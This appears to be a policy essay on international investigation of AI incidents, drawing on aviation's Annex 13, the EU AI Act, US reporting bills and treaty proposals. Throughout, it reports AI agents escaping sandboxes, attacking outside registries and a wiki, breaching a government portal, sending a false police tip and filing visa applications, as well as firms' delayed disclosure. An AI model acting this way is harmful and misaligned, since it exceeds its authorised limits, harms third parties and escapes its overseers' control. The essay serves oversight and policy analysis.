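Under paragraph 6.6.1, if the lead country publishes neither a report nor an interim statement within a reasonable time, a country that took part in the investigation may ask it in writing for consent to release the safety issues that have come up. If the lead country agrees, or doesn't reply within 30 days, the country that asked should publish them after consulting the other participants. This is only a Recommendation, and the lead country can block the release by refusing within the 30 days. The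 public has learned more about China Eastern flight 5735 through American freedom of information law than through this procedure.

### Ukraine International Airlines flight 752

On 8 January 2020, an air defence unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down a Ukrainian Boeing 737 a few minutes after it left Tehran for Kyiv, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired missiles at American bases in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected retaliation, but it had not closed its airspace to civil flights. The government denied for three days that a missile had hit the aircraft before admitting it.

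Iran led the investigation as the State of Occurrence. Ukraine had the right to an accredited representative because the aircraft was registered there and the airline was Ukrainian. Canada had lost 55 citizens, but Annex 13 entitled it only to appoint an expert. Iran kept the flight recorders until July, when the BEA read them out in Paris. The recorders had stopped 19 seconds after the first explosion, so they did not record the second missile.

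Iran published its final report in March 2021, about 14 months after the crash. The report said that soldiers had moved the missile unit without realigning it properly, and that the operator had mistaken the airliner for an incoming threat and fired without permission. Canada's Transportation Safety Board objected that the report described what had happened but didn't properly explain why. A separate Canadian forensic team found no evidence that the attack was premeditated and blamed failures by Iran's civil and military authorities. But the team had no access to the crash site, the wreckage or the witnesses, so it couldn't check Iran's account against the original evidence.

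Iran had come close to meeting the twelve-month target, and neither remedy in Annex 13 would have made much difference. Other countries could dissent from the report, but that wouldn't get them the military records. Paragraph 6.6.1 didn't help them either, because Iran had published something. A government can do more damage to an investigation by controlling the evidence than by missing a deadline. So can a developer that promptly publishes an account of an incident but leaves out what its staff knew beforehand.

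In 2023 Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom sued Iran at the International Court of Justice under a 1971 treaty on attacks against civil aircraft. They accused it, among other things, of failing to impartially investigate and prosecute those responsible. By then they were seeking to assign blame, partly because the safety investigation had not given them an explanation they could trust.

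### What Amendment 20 changes

ICAO's governing council adopted Amendment 20 to Annex 13 on 27 March 2026, and it will apply from 23 November 2028. In its announcement, ICAO said that recent accidents linked to suspected unlawful interference had raised doubts about whether investigators could work independently or complete their investigations. Some countries had ended investigations early or transferred them entirely to other organisations.

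ICAO's new material on conflicts of interest is mostly guidance. ICAO suggests that a country whose interests might undermine confidence in the findings could delegate the investigation to another country or a regional body, invite ICAO or third countries to observe, and give the public verified facts promptly. It also encourages better communication with victims' families. The existing rule on unrestricted access to evidence is stronger, and ICAO changed its wording to stop authorities from reading restrictions into it.

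| Rule | Status | How a country can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a final report, if possible within twelve months | Standard | Miss the target and issue empty interim statements |
| Append other countries' technical comments if they ask | Standard | Publish no report, or ignore the request |
| Let participating countries release safety issues | Recommendation | Refuse within 30 days |
| Give investigators unrestricted access to evidence | Standard, with clearer wording from 2028 | Notify ICAO of a different national rule, or disobey |
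| Delegate the investigation, or invite observers | Guidance | Do nothing |

Countries can legally depart from even the Standards. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2026) explains that the amendment binds countries under Article 90 of the Chicago Convention unless a majority of them register their disapproval. But under Article 38, a country that finds it impracticable to comply can notify ICAO of the difference between its own rules and the Standard. The EU decided to support the amendment and comply with it. A notified difference at least lets other countries learn about a restriction before a crash rather than after one.

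Stovold and colleagues think the amendment does more than ICAO's announcement suggests. They describe a duty to complete and publish every investigation, regardless of any criminal proceedings, and call the new treatment of delegation a substantive shift. But they wrote before ICAO had published a consolidated text, and relied on ICAO's explanatory material and the EU's decision. They agree that the amendment contains no sanctions.

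These changes probably wouldn't have rescued the investigation of flight 752. Iran could already have delegated it, and within days of the crash ICAO had accepted an Iranian invitation to send expert advisers. The clearer rule on evidence would have given Iran's civilian investigators a better argument when they asked the Revolutionary Guards for records, but they would still have needed somebody in Tehran to enforce the rule.

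### The EU's powers over developers

The European Commission can penalise a developer that refuses to cooperate, even an American one, if it offers its models in the EU. The EU AI Act gives these powers to the Commission alone, which exercises them through its AI Office. They cover general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and developers of models that pose "systemic risk" have the heaviest duties.

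| Article | What it provides | Use in an incident investigation |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | Developers of systemic-risk models must assess and reduce risks, and report serious incidents without undue delay | The developer's first account |
| 91 | The Commission may demand documents and information | Logs, test results and safety procedures |
| 92 | The Commission may evaluate a model, appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including source code | Questions to the model, and replays |
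| 93 | The Commission may require safety measures, or restrict or withdraw a model | Pressure to cooperate |
| 101 | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Punishment for refusing, or for misleading answers |

A company with annual sales of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion, which is a much more serious threat than the NTSB's removal of Tesla from an investigation.

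Article 92 is the most useful of these provisions for establishing why a model acted. It provides for access through an API, the interface that customers' programs use, and through "further appropriate technical means and tools". This wording is broad enough to cover replays in a secure enclave, although the Act has no explicit provision for them. But the Commission can order an evaluation only when the information it has obtained under Article 91 is insufficient, or when it is investigating systemic risks. The AI Office is still working out how to carry out these evaluations. The European Commission's *Call for participants* seeks expert advice on "embedded evaluations" of systemic-risk models, a term that suggests evaluators working inside the developer.

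A panel of independent scientists can also prompt the Commission to act. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a guide on artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that the panel can alert the AI Office to a risk by a simple majority. A request for information needs the support of a third of its members. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists 60 members, including citizens of Canada, China and the United States, as well as Hjalmar Wijk, one of METR's investigators at OpenAI. All serve in a personal capacity and have signed declarations of confidentiality. A foreign expert can therefore help the Commission frame its questions, but doesn't represent a foreign government and must keep the answers confidential.

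These powers would not help investigate an AI incident like flight 752, because the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

### The first requests

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and used them for the first time later that month, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It asked some of the most advanced developers how they prevented people or AI systems from stealing their models, what access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored models after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, would not name the companies. A developer that doesn't answer receives a second request and can then be fined.

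In September, independent researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had also targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. OpenAI said that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit a security flaw. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report on Hugging Face but not on RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Euractiv also wrote that the company had not reported the wiki takeover, whereas Rabiega quoted the Commission as saying that it had. Both accounts could be right if OpenAI reported the takeover late.

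Euractiv suggested that OpenAI might be reading the duty to report "serious incidents" narrowly. The Act leaves some room for this, because it doesn't say exactly how serious an incident must be. A developer that decides for itself whether an incident meets the threshold, using facts that only it has, is unlikely to report too much.

By 9 October, the European Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' attacks, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which cites Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says the panel contributed some of the questions. The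 Commission asked about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether it had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their safety and security practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

Unlike METR, the Commission could ask OpenAI about other incidents under threat of a fine. It may not have got a complete answer, because it has to rely on the companies' own searches. An open letter summarised by Uuk and signed by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, among others, urges the EU to develop ways to verify what developers declare. It also calls on the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal of models from the market.

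The Commission may now open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing the proceedings, which could open in December or slip to January. On the record, a spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

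### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

OpenAI and Anthropic were testing their models when the agents attacked outsiders. Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development carried out before a model goes on the market or into service, and Constantin reports that some lawyers think this puts the incidents outside the AI Office's authority. According to Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), Virkkunen disagrees and says existing legislation can deal with rogue systems.

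The developers have a reasonable argument. The exemption lets them find out what a model can do before they sell it, and a test of hacking ability is the kind of research regulators want. If every failed test could lead to a fine, companies might run fewer tests.

But the exemption is harder to apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the Hugging Face attack. That model was already available to the public, so OpenAI can't easily describe its use as testing before release. The company has a better case for most of the agents, which ran on an unreleased model. Article 2(8) also ends with an exception: "Testing in real world conditions shall not be covered by that exclusion." The agents did act on real systems, but the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, which hardly describes an escape from a sandbox.

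The Commission may be able to avoid this argument. According to the people who spoke to Bloomberg, it could treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The violation would then be the company's poor risk management, and the attack would be evidence of it. Courts have not yet decided whether this approach works. If it doesn't, the Act will apply least to the models that developers test with the fewest safeguards.

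*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack, but that similar incidents in future may fall outside the reporting duty. Herbosch is a member of the scientific panel, so this criticism of the law comes partly from an insider.

### American reporting laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". Arnold and Llerena found that the three laws define the term identically, so the doubts they raise about whether California's law covers the Hugging Face attack also apply to the other two. California's law is in force and normally gives developers 15 days to report. From 1 January 2027, New York will give them 72 hours. The Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027.

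Congress has not passed an equivalent, nor has it decided who should investigate an incident or how long they should take. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* reported that the White House's framework for overseeing advanced models had no process for companies to report incidents publicly before a model's release. Officials showed companies the final version in early August but did not let them photograph it.

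The proposed FRONTIER Act would fill part of this gap. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack. It would apply to any developer that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have 72 hours to report unauthorised access to a model's weights, deception of the developer to subvert its controls, or loss of control, even if nobody was harmed. They would probably have to report an escape like the one at OpenAI. The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

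| Law | Must harm have occurred? | What a report contains | Access for a foreign investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | Usually; the exception is deception of the developer that shows greater catastrophic risk | Little more than the date and a short summary | None |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Not for weight theft, deception or loss of control | Date, why the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use | None |
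| EU AI Act | Yes, for a "serious incident" | Relevant information and possible corrective measures | Possible under a confidentiality agreement |

The FRONTIER Act would give the government more reports but no new way to investigate them, such as the power to subpoena witnesses or demand documents. It would also override the three states' reporting rules. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

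None of the American laws would give Austria's investigators a transcript of the wiki takeover. California accepts reports from members of the public, so Leitner could in principle send one, but he would have no right to see what OpenAI had said. California's officials may pass reports to the federal government and other state agencies, but the law doesn't mention foreign governments. The EU's arrangement is more open, because Article 78 allows the Commission to share confidential information with foreign regulators. Arnold and Llerena point out that the United States could benefit from this, since the AI Office may soon know things about American models that American officials don't. Within the EU, Austria's authorities can ask the Commission to use its powers on their behalf.

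American courts offer another route. Under section 1782 of title 28 of the U.S. Code, a federal judge may order someone in the United States to provide evidence for a proceeding before a foreign tribunal. In *Intel v. AMD* (2004), the Supreme Court held that the European Commission could count as a tribunal when it decides competition cases. Judges can refuse these requests, however, and the judge in that case ultimately did. In 2022 the Court limited section 1782 to proceedings before bodies with governmental authority to adjudicate disputes. A foreign prosecutor or regulator may therefore get evidence this way, but a safety investigation that promises not to assign blame probably doesn't qualify, because it doesn't decide liability.

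### Compulsion and candour

The AI Office can get evidence from a company because it can punish the company for withholding it. But it can also fine the company for what the evidence shows, which gives staff a reason to say as little as possible. In competition cases, the EU's Court of Justice has ruled that companies must hand over existing documents and answer factual questions but don't have to admit that they broke the law. The same rule probably applies to AI investigations. If so, the Commission can demand the network settings from a failed test, but it would have much more trouble getting a candid account from the engineers who ran it.

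Developers can point out that Anthropic compared Mythos 5 with a retrained copy without being ordered to, and that a demand for documents would not have produced the comparison because it didn't exist yet. OpenAI and Anthropic also volunteered information about their incidents and may now face formal proceedings, while a competitor that never searched its transcripts has nothing to hand over. Arnold and Llerena recognise the problem and suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some reports, and send a short notice during an emergency and the details later.

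Those who favour compulsion can reply that companies tend to stop disclosing voluntarily when disclosure would embarrass them. Outsiders revealed both the wiki takeover and the RubyGems incident. A company that reports one incident and not another may have good reasons, but nobody else can check them. The Commission can also order new tests under Article 92, so it isn't limited to existing documents. It could have Mythos 5 replayed with different evidence, although the article has no explicit provision for making a developer train another copy.

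The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can subpoena a company's records but can't fine the company, and manufacturers still send engineers to its investigations. This suggests that the threat of punishment discourages candour more than the power to demand evidence does, though manufacturers also join to influence the findings and learn about faults in their products.

The United States tried voluntary investigations, with mixed results. In 2022 the government set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, modelling it on the NTSB but giving it no subpoena power. Microsoft cooperated with the board's inquiry into a break-in at the company's email service. In November 2023 Microsoft told the board that its published explanation of the break-in was inaccurate, but it didn't correct the explanation until the following March, after repeated questions from the board. So a voluntary inquiry can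 get at the truth if the company keeps answering. The board didn't last, because it rested on an executive order rather than an act of Congress. In January 2025 the government dismissed its members in the middle of another investigation.

In European aviation law, Regulation 996/2010 lets accident investigators demand records and question witnesses, but it restricts the use of witness statements for other purposes. The EU could give similar powers to an AI investigation body that is separate from the AI Office. The body could compel a developer to preserve its logs and run replays, and could punish it for destroying or falsifying evidence. Statements from staff would stay with the investigators unless a court found an overriding reason to release them. The AI Office could still request the same logs and impose a fine, but it would have to make its case without using those statements.

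A European law protecting staff could stop European courts from using an engineer's statement, but it would not bind an American court hearing a victim's claim against OpenAI.

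## Whether a treaty on AI incident investigation would work

A treaty could give an engineer's statement the same protection in American and European courts. It could also settle which country leads an inquiry and oblige the developer's home country to help. The case for such a treaty, an Annex 13 for AI, rests on five premises:

1. The same failures recur across developers.
2. The lessons of an investigation benefit everyone.
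3. A developer's account of its own incident is not enough.
4. Investigators can protect a developer's secrets during an inquiry.
5. Governments would consent.

### The five premises

Failures seem to recur. Matias and Zhang (2026) point out in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that after the Hugging Face attack, developers quickly found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed. Similar incidents may still have different causes. OpenAI's agents broke out of a sandbox, while Anthropic's used a connection that somebody had left open, and three Claude models seem to have attacked strangers for three different reasons. But impossible tasks are a recurring factor. Many of OpenAI's agents had tasks with no legitimate solution, a faulty prompt led some of AISI's agents to believe that theirs had none, and Anthropic thinks it probably made Mythos 5 worse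 by leaving out training exercises on such tasks.

Any developer could act on that pattern by giving agents an acceptable way to give up, so at least some lessons benefit everyone. Others would mostly benefit rivals, because the more closely a report explains why training produced a reckless model, the more it will resemble advice on how to train a good one. Publishing reports also isn't enough. Sidhu and colleagues note that collecting information about incidents does not in itself reduce risk, and that the analysis of AI incidents is still at an early stage.

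The best evidence against relying on a developer's own account is that Anthropic withdrew much of its July explanation, although it seems to have been trying to be candid. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026) argues that the company closest to the evidence is also under the most pressure to produce a coherent story quickly. However, Anthropic corrected itself through experiments its own staff ran. Outsiders can also do worse than the company. NASA had broad access to Toyota's code and still repeated a false statement about the car's memory. An independent but poorly equipped inquiry could make a bad explanation look official.

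There are good precedents for protecting secrets during an investigation. Michael Barr's team read Toyota's code in a guarded room, and a secure enclave could replay an incident without showing anyone the model's weights. But confidentiality works partly because somebody can punish a breach. An American judge could punish an expert who leaked Toyota's code, but would have little power over an investigator employed by a foreign government.

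American lawmakers already worry about foreign copying. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, describes a plan for the US standards agency, NIST, to help companies counter distillation. In distillation, a rival trains its own model on another model's outputs, and replays produce many such outputs. A treaty open to every country would therefore have to let most investigators see only results, or let each country decide which foreign investigators to admit.

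Governments have consented to a similar arrangement in aviation, even when they distrusted each other. China sent the flight data recorder from flight 5735 to a laboratory in Washington. But countries that join the aviation system gain access to international air travel, and an AI treaty offers no comparable reward, since companies can already sell their models abroad without one. The United States has also said it doesn't want a new institution. In September the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that worries about control of AI were no reason to constrain it with a "new global governance structure" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*).

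The evidence for the first three premises is strong enough to justify outside investigations, but each country could set those up alone. An international agreement is needed when the developer's records are in another country. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal used by Services Australia, the government's social services agency. OpenAI learned of the breach in August. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Australia's prime minister said the company did not notify him until 10 September, when it sent its findings to a general government email inbox. Australia could create an excellent investigation agency and still have no access to OpenAI's records in the United States.

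### Who would investigate

Senator Ed Markey has proposed a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations, an American body similar in principle to the NTSB. The president would appoint its five members to five-year terms, subject to Senate confirmation, with no more than three from one party. The board could subpoena witnesses and would employ engineers, malware analysts and forensic experts. It would examine near misses as well as successful attacks, and would not assign legal fault or liability.

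In November a bipartisan group introduced another bill, which would create a review board for both cybersecurity and AI (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). Support from both parties should improve the bill's chances of passing. The board would mainly review attacks by AI agents that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure. An Austrian wiki is neither, so the bill might give the United States a capable investigator but leave out many of the people abroad whom American models harm.

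GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief by Zaheed Kara, recommends that American states and the EU require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, specify what data developers must preserve, and try out "safe harbor" arrangements to encourage early, candid reports. Kara notes that California officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. Hundreds of agents took part in that break-in, so a threshold that excludes it will exclude nearly all incidents.

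Some proposals would give one agency several jobs. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, a 2025 proposal, would have a government agency receive companies' reports, contain incidents and strengthen defences against future ones. This would be fast, but the agency might later have to judge its own response. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes the separation of airlines, regulators and investigators as essential in aviation, and says that without it incident reporting tends to be "either suppressed by operators or politicised by regulators".

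National AI institutes could also investigate jointly. Britain's AISI and its counterparts in Japan, Singapore, Canada and elsewhere belong to a network that has already run joint tests of models. They also already have the kind of technical staff that a new board would have to recruit. However, they depend largely on developers' cooperation, and AISI was the operator in one of the incidents, so it couldn't credibly lead every inquiry.

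The closest model for a new international body is probably the International AI Organization, which Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023. It would certify countries' oversight of AI, and members could refuse goods whose supply chains relied on AI from uncertified countries. The organisation would check governments rather than investigate incidents, but the threat of lost trade would give it a sanction that ICAO lacks when countries leave investigations unfinished.

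A standing investigator under contract wouldn't need a treaty or a new law. A developer would agree in advance on the investigator's scope, fee, access and right to publish, so it couldn't renegotiate them after an embarrassing incident. METR's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic are a start, but the companies made them after the incidents. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) goes further, proposing that developers be required to accept embedded independent reviewers.

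| Investigator | Power to get evidence | Independence from the developer | Use to a foreign victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markey's board | Subpoena | Strong | Limited, unless the attack also affected systems the bill covers |
| Joint inquiry by AI institutes | Mostly voluntary cooperation | Strong, unless an institute ran the test | Good, if the victim's country takes part |
| International AI Organization | None directly; could withhold certification | Strong | Indirect |
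| Standing contractor | Whatever the contract promises | Partial | Depends on the right to share findings |

Markey's board would be the best of these at getting evidence from an American developer. It would be more useful abroad if Congress let it accept foreign representatives and share its findings with them. The United States could do that without creating an international body.

### Sharing, regulation and lawsuits

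Companies can warn one another without waiting for governments. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share information about flaws in models, threats such as unauthorised access to them, and dangerous capabilities. They may use this information only for safety and security. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) says that the first year led to concrete improvements at member companies, but doesn't describe them.

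The Forum argues that companies will share less if sharing a warning can trigger a legal duty to report. It also expects broad definitions of an incident to overwhelm officials with trivial reports, and short deadlines to make reports unreliable. It would leave most near misses to voluntary channels, whereas Kara would make reporting them mandatory. The Forum is right that engineers can discuss an unconfirmed weakness more freely than lawyers can report it. But an agent acting on a stranger's computer is more than an early warning, even if it did no harm, and the stranger deserves to know.

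The researchers' count of the agents' wiki posts begins on 11 May, a day before the Frontier Model Forum published its position. OpenAI may later have warned the other members, but the agreement did not require anyone to warn the wiki. The Forum is also not trying to do a government's job. In slides for a NIST workshop that week, it said it is "not involved in mandatory incident reporting".

A regulator with a large enough market doesn't need a treaty. The European Commission can demand information from an American developer and fine it for refusing. Other countries could adopt similar laws. A developer would probably prefer one thorough inquiry to twenty incompatible ones, so it would have a reason to cooperate with the first. OpenAI has also backed a measure that would require independent audits (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

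This works better for the EU than for a small country that a developer could leave without much loss. European law also relies heavily on developers' own investigations. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the AI Act requires providers to investigate incidents but doesn't specifically require providers of AI systems to report what they find. The EU's code of practice calls for more structured reports from developers of the most powerful general-purpose models.

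The Toyota case is the best argument for leaving investigations to the courts. Barr's team worked for people suing the company and obtained sworn testimony and code that NASA had never seen. Courts also compensate victims, which a safety investigation doesn't. But the verdict didn't come until 2013, though some of the complaints dated from 2000. A lawsuit also requires someone whose losses are large enough to justify the cost, or a lawyer willing to take the risk. The wiki's moderator lost time deleting pages, and damages for that would hardly cover an expert's fees for the first week of reviewing code.

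The threat of lawsuits can also make the record less candid. Hoefer (2026) observes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a candid report may be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to an engineer. An agreement could protect staff statements while leaving the logs available to courts, as aviation law broadly does.

### Where aviation is a poor model

Nobody certifies an AI model's design the way regulators certify an aircraft's, so an investigator often has neither an approved standard to compare the model with nor an authority to send recommendations to. Boeing has built versions of the 737 since the 1960s, and a regulator must approve each design. When investigators find a fault, thousands of aircraft may still have it, and the regulator can order airlines to fix them.

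Models also change much faster than aircraft. Anthropic had moved on to Mythos 5.2 less than four months after Mythos 5's attack in AISI's test. A final report that met Annex 13's twelve-month target would describe a model that few people still used. The preliminary report that aviation investigators send within 30 days would suit AI better. A final report could still be useful if it dealt with training methods or test networks, which may stay in use for several generations of models.

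Aircraft manufacturers compete hard, but they all need passengers to be willing to fly. AI developers similarly share some interest in public trust. In September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the Security Council for international safeguards, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for common standards on testing and loss of control. However, a developer that discloses how to prevent misconduct may also help a competitor build a more reliable agent. Governments also see leading models as strategic assets, and a thief can copy a model's weights far more easily than a factory can copy an airliner from its drawings.

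A crash is also hard to hide because it leaves wreckage and usually grieving families, whereas an incident involving an AI agent may leave little more than a few lines in a log. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police in July, and the company detected it only in late September. A duty to investigate would not have helped in August, because nobody yet knew that an incident had occurred.

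The comparison with aviation is weaker still for models with published weights. Matias and Zhang cite University of Toronto research showing that such models, running locally, could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. The model's developer might have no transcripts and not know who released the worm. If so, giving the developer's home country a special role in the inquiry, as Annex 13 does for the State of Design, would provide technical advice but not the missing evidence.

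One advantage of published weights is that investigators can run the model without asking permission. More generally, replay makes some AI incidents easier to investigate than plane crashes. Investigators can put a model back into roughly the same situation a hundred times and change the information it is given. The NTSB could test a Boeing 767 in a simulator, but it couldn't replay the relief first officer's decisions this way. Teams in two countries could run the same replays of a model separately and compare their counts.

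This works only if the developer has kept the right model, along with the prompts, tools and summaries that shaped its behaviour. METR couldn't try it on OpenAI's internal model, which had been deactivated. An AI treaty should therefore put much more weight on preserving evidence than on guarding the place where the harm occurred.

### American and Chinese incentives

On 25 September, two days after Kratsios rejected a new global structure, the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The countries also agreed to a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one refers to "SI", for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred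 name for AI.

The agreement says very little about how the channel would work. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted each country to be able to alert the other quickly if one of its models caused serious trouble. But by mid-November neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Neither statement mentions an investigation.

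A warning channel suits both governments because it reduces the risk that one will mistake an accident for an attack. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese ministry during a test, Beijing would have good reason to suspect espionage. Xiyue recommends that governments agree on a technical channel in advance and use it to exchange limited evidence before blaming anyone publicly. Either side could report that a test went wrong at a certain time without revealing the model.

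An investigation treaty would place more demands on the United States than on other countries. Most of the leading proprietary models come from American companies, so the US government would answer foreign governments' questions more often than it asked its own. In return, it would be notified of foreign incidents that affected Americans and would receive logs from victims abroad. That may seem a poor exchange while American models are ahead, but it would look better after a serious attack by a Chinese model.

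China would have less to lose by giving investigators access to its models, because its developers publish the weights of many of their best ones. But it would still have to produce transcripts and let foreigners question staff, and its conduct in the flight 5735 and Yi Peng 3 inquiries suggests that it would resist. The two leaders' public statements are weak evidence of which country would open its records. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that Xi Jinping has called for AI to develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it threatens humanity.

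Britain may try to find a compromise. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Security Council that his government would put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027 and seek a single set of global standards. Getting countries to use the same procedures will be slow. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) lists global harmonisation, inconsistent definitions and a near absence of enforcement among the challenges.

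### What a minimal agreement could contain

Governments could start with four commitments that involve no foreign inspectors and no transfer of weights.

The first would be notification. If an agent acted without authorisation on systems in another country, the developer or operator would tell its own government, which would alert a named office in the affected country. A deadline of 72 hours from discovery would fit the FRONTIER Act. The notice should give the dates of the event and its discovery, so that others can see how long the company took to notice. Under this rule, Australia would have heard from the US government in August, rather than through a general inbox in September.

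The agreement could borrow its trigger for an investigation from American guidance. In October, NIST, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, published voluntary practices for AI training and testing. As Hoefer explains, the guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. The definition doesn't require harm to anyone outside the company. It fits an episode in which an Anthropic model meant to practise on a copy of a government form found the real one and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. But it excludes actions that an attacker directed, so an international agreement should also cover those if their effects cross a border.

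Next, the developer would preserve the evidence, and should start as soon as it discovers the incident. It would keep the logs, the exact model version, the prompts and the software around the model until every affected country had finished asking questions. Xiyue suggests securing this material within six hours, before anyone settles on an explanation. The October guidance already recommends preserving evidence and keeping tamper-resistant logs, and a bill introduced in July would require companies to preserve forensic records, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). Under a treaty, American companies would therefore be accepting a duty that their own government has begun to ask of them.

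Affected countries would also have a right to submit questions, including requests for replays with particular edits. The developer would run the replays under its own government's supervision and return the results. It could decline to answer on grounds such as security, but would have to give the reason to both governments. The answers to many useful questions would reveal nothing about the model. For example, Austria could begin by asking what task OpenAI's agents were doing when they took over the wiki, since outsiders still disagree about what the task was.

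Finally, an AI agreement should let every affected country publish its disagreement with the findings separately, because Ethiopia showed how an investigating country can avoid Annex 13's rule on appending comments. Affected countries should be able to publish once they have removed protected material, whether or not the investigating country issues a report. They should also be able to list unanswered questions, since embarrassment might be the only penalty for refusing to answer.

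These commitments wouldn't detect an incident that the developer had missed, or make a hostile government tell the truth. A foreign investigator would depend on the developer's home government to check that the company had run the replays properly. Still, the commitments would have improved every cross-border case of 2026 without requiring the United States to accept a new global institution. Even if Washington accepted only notification and preservation at first, the agreement would be worth having, because other countries could negotiate over their questions later but couldn't have a model replayed once its developer had deleted it.
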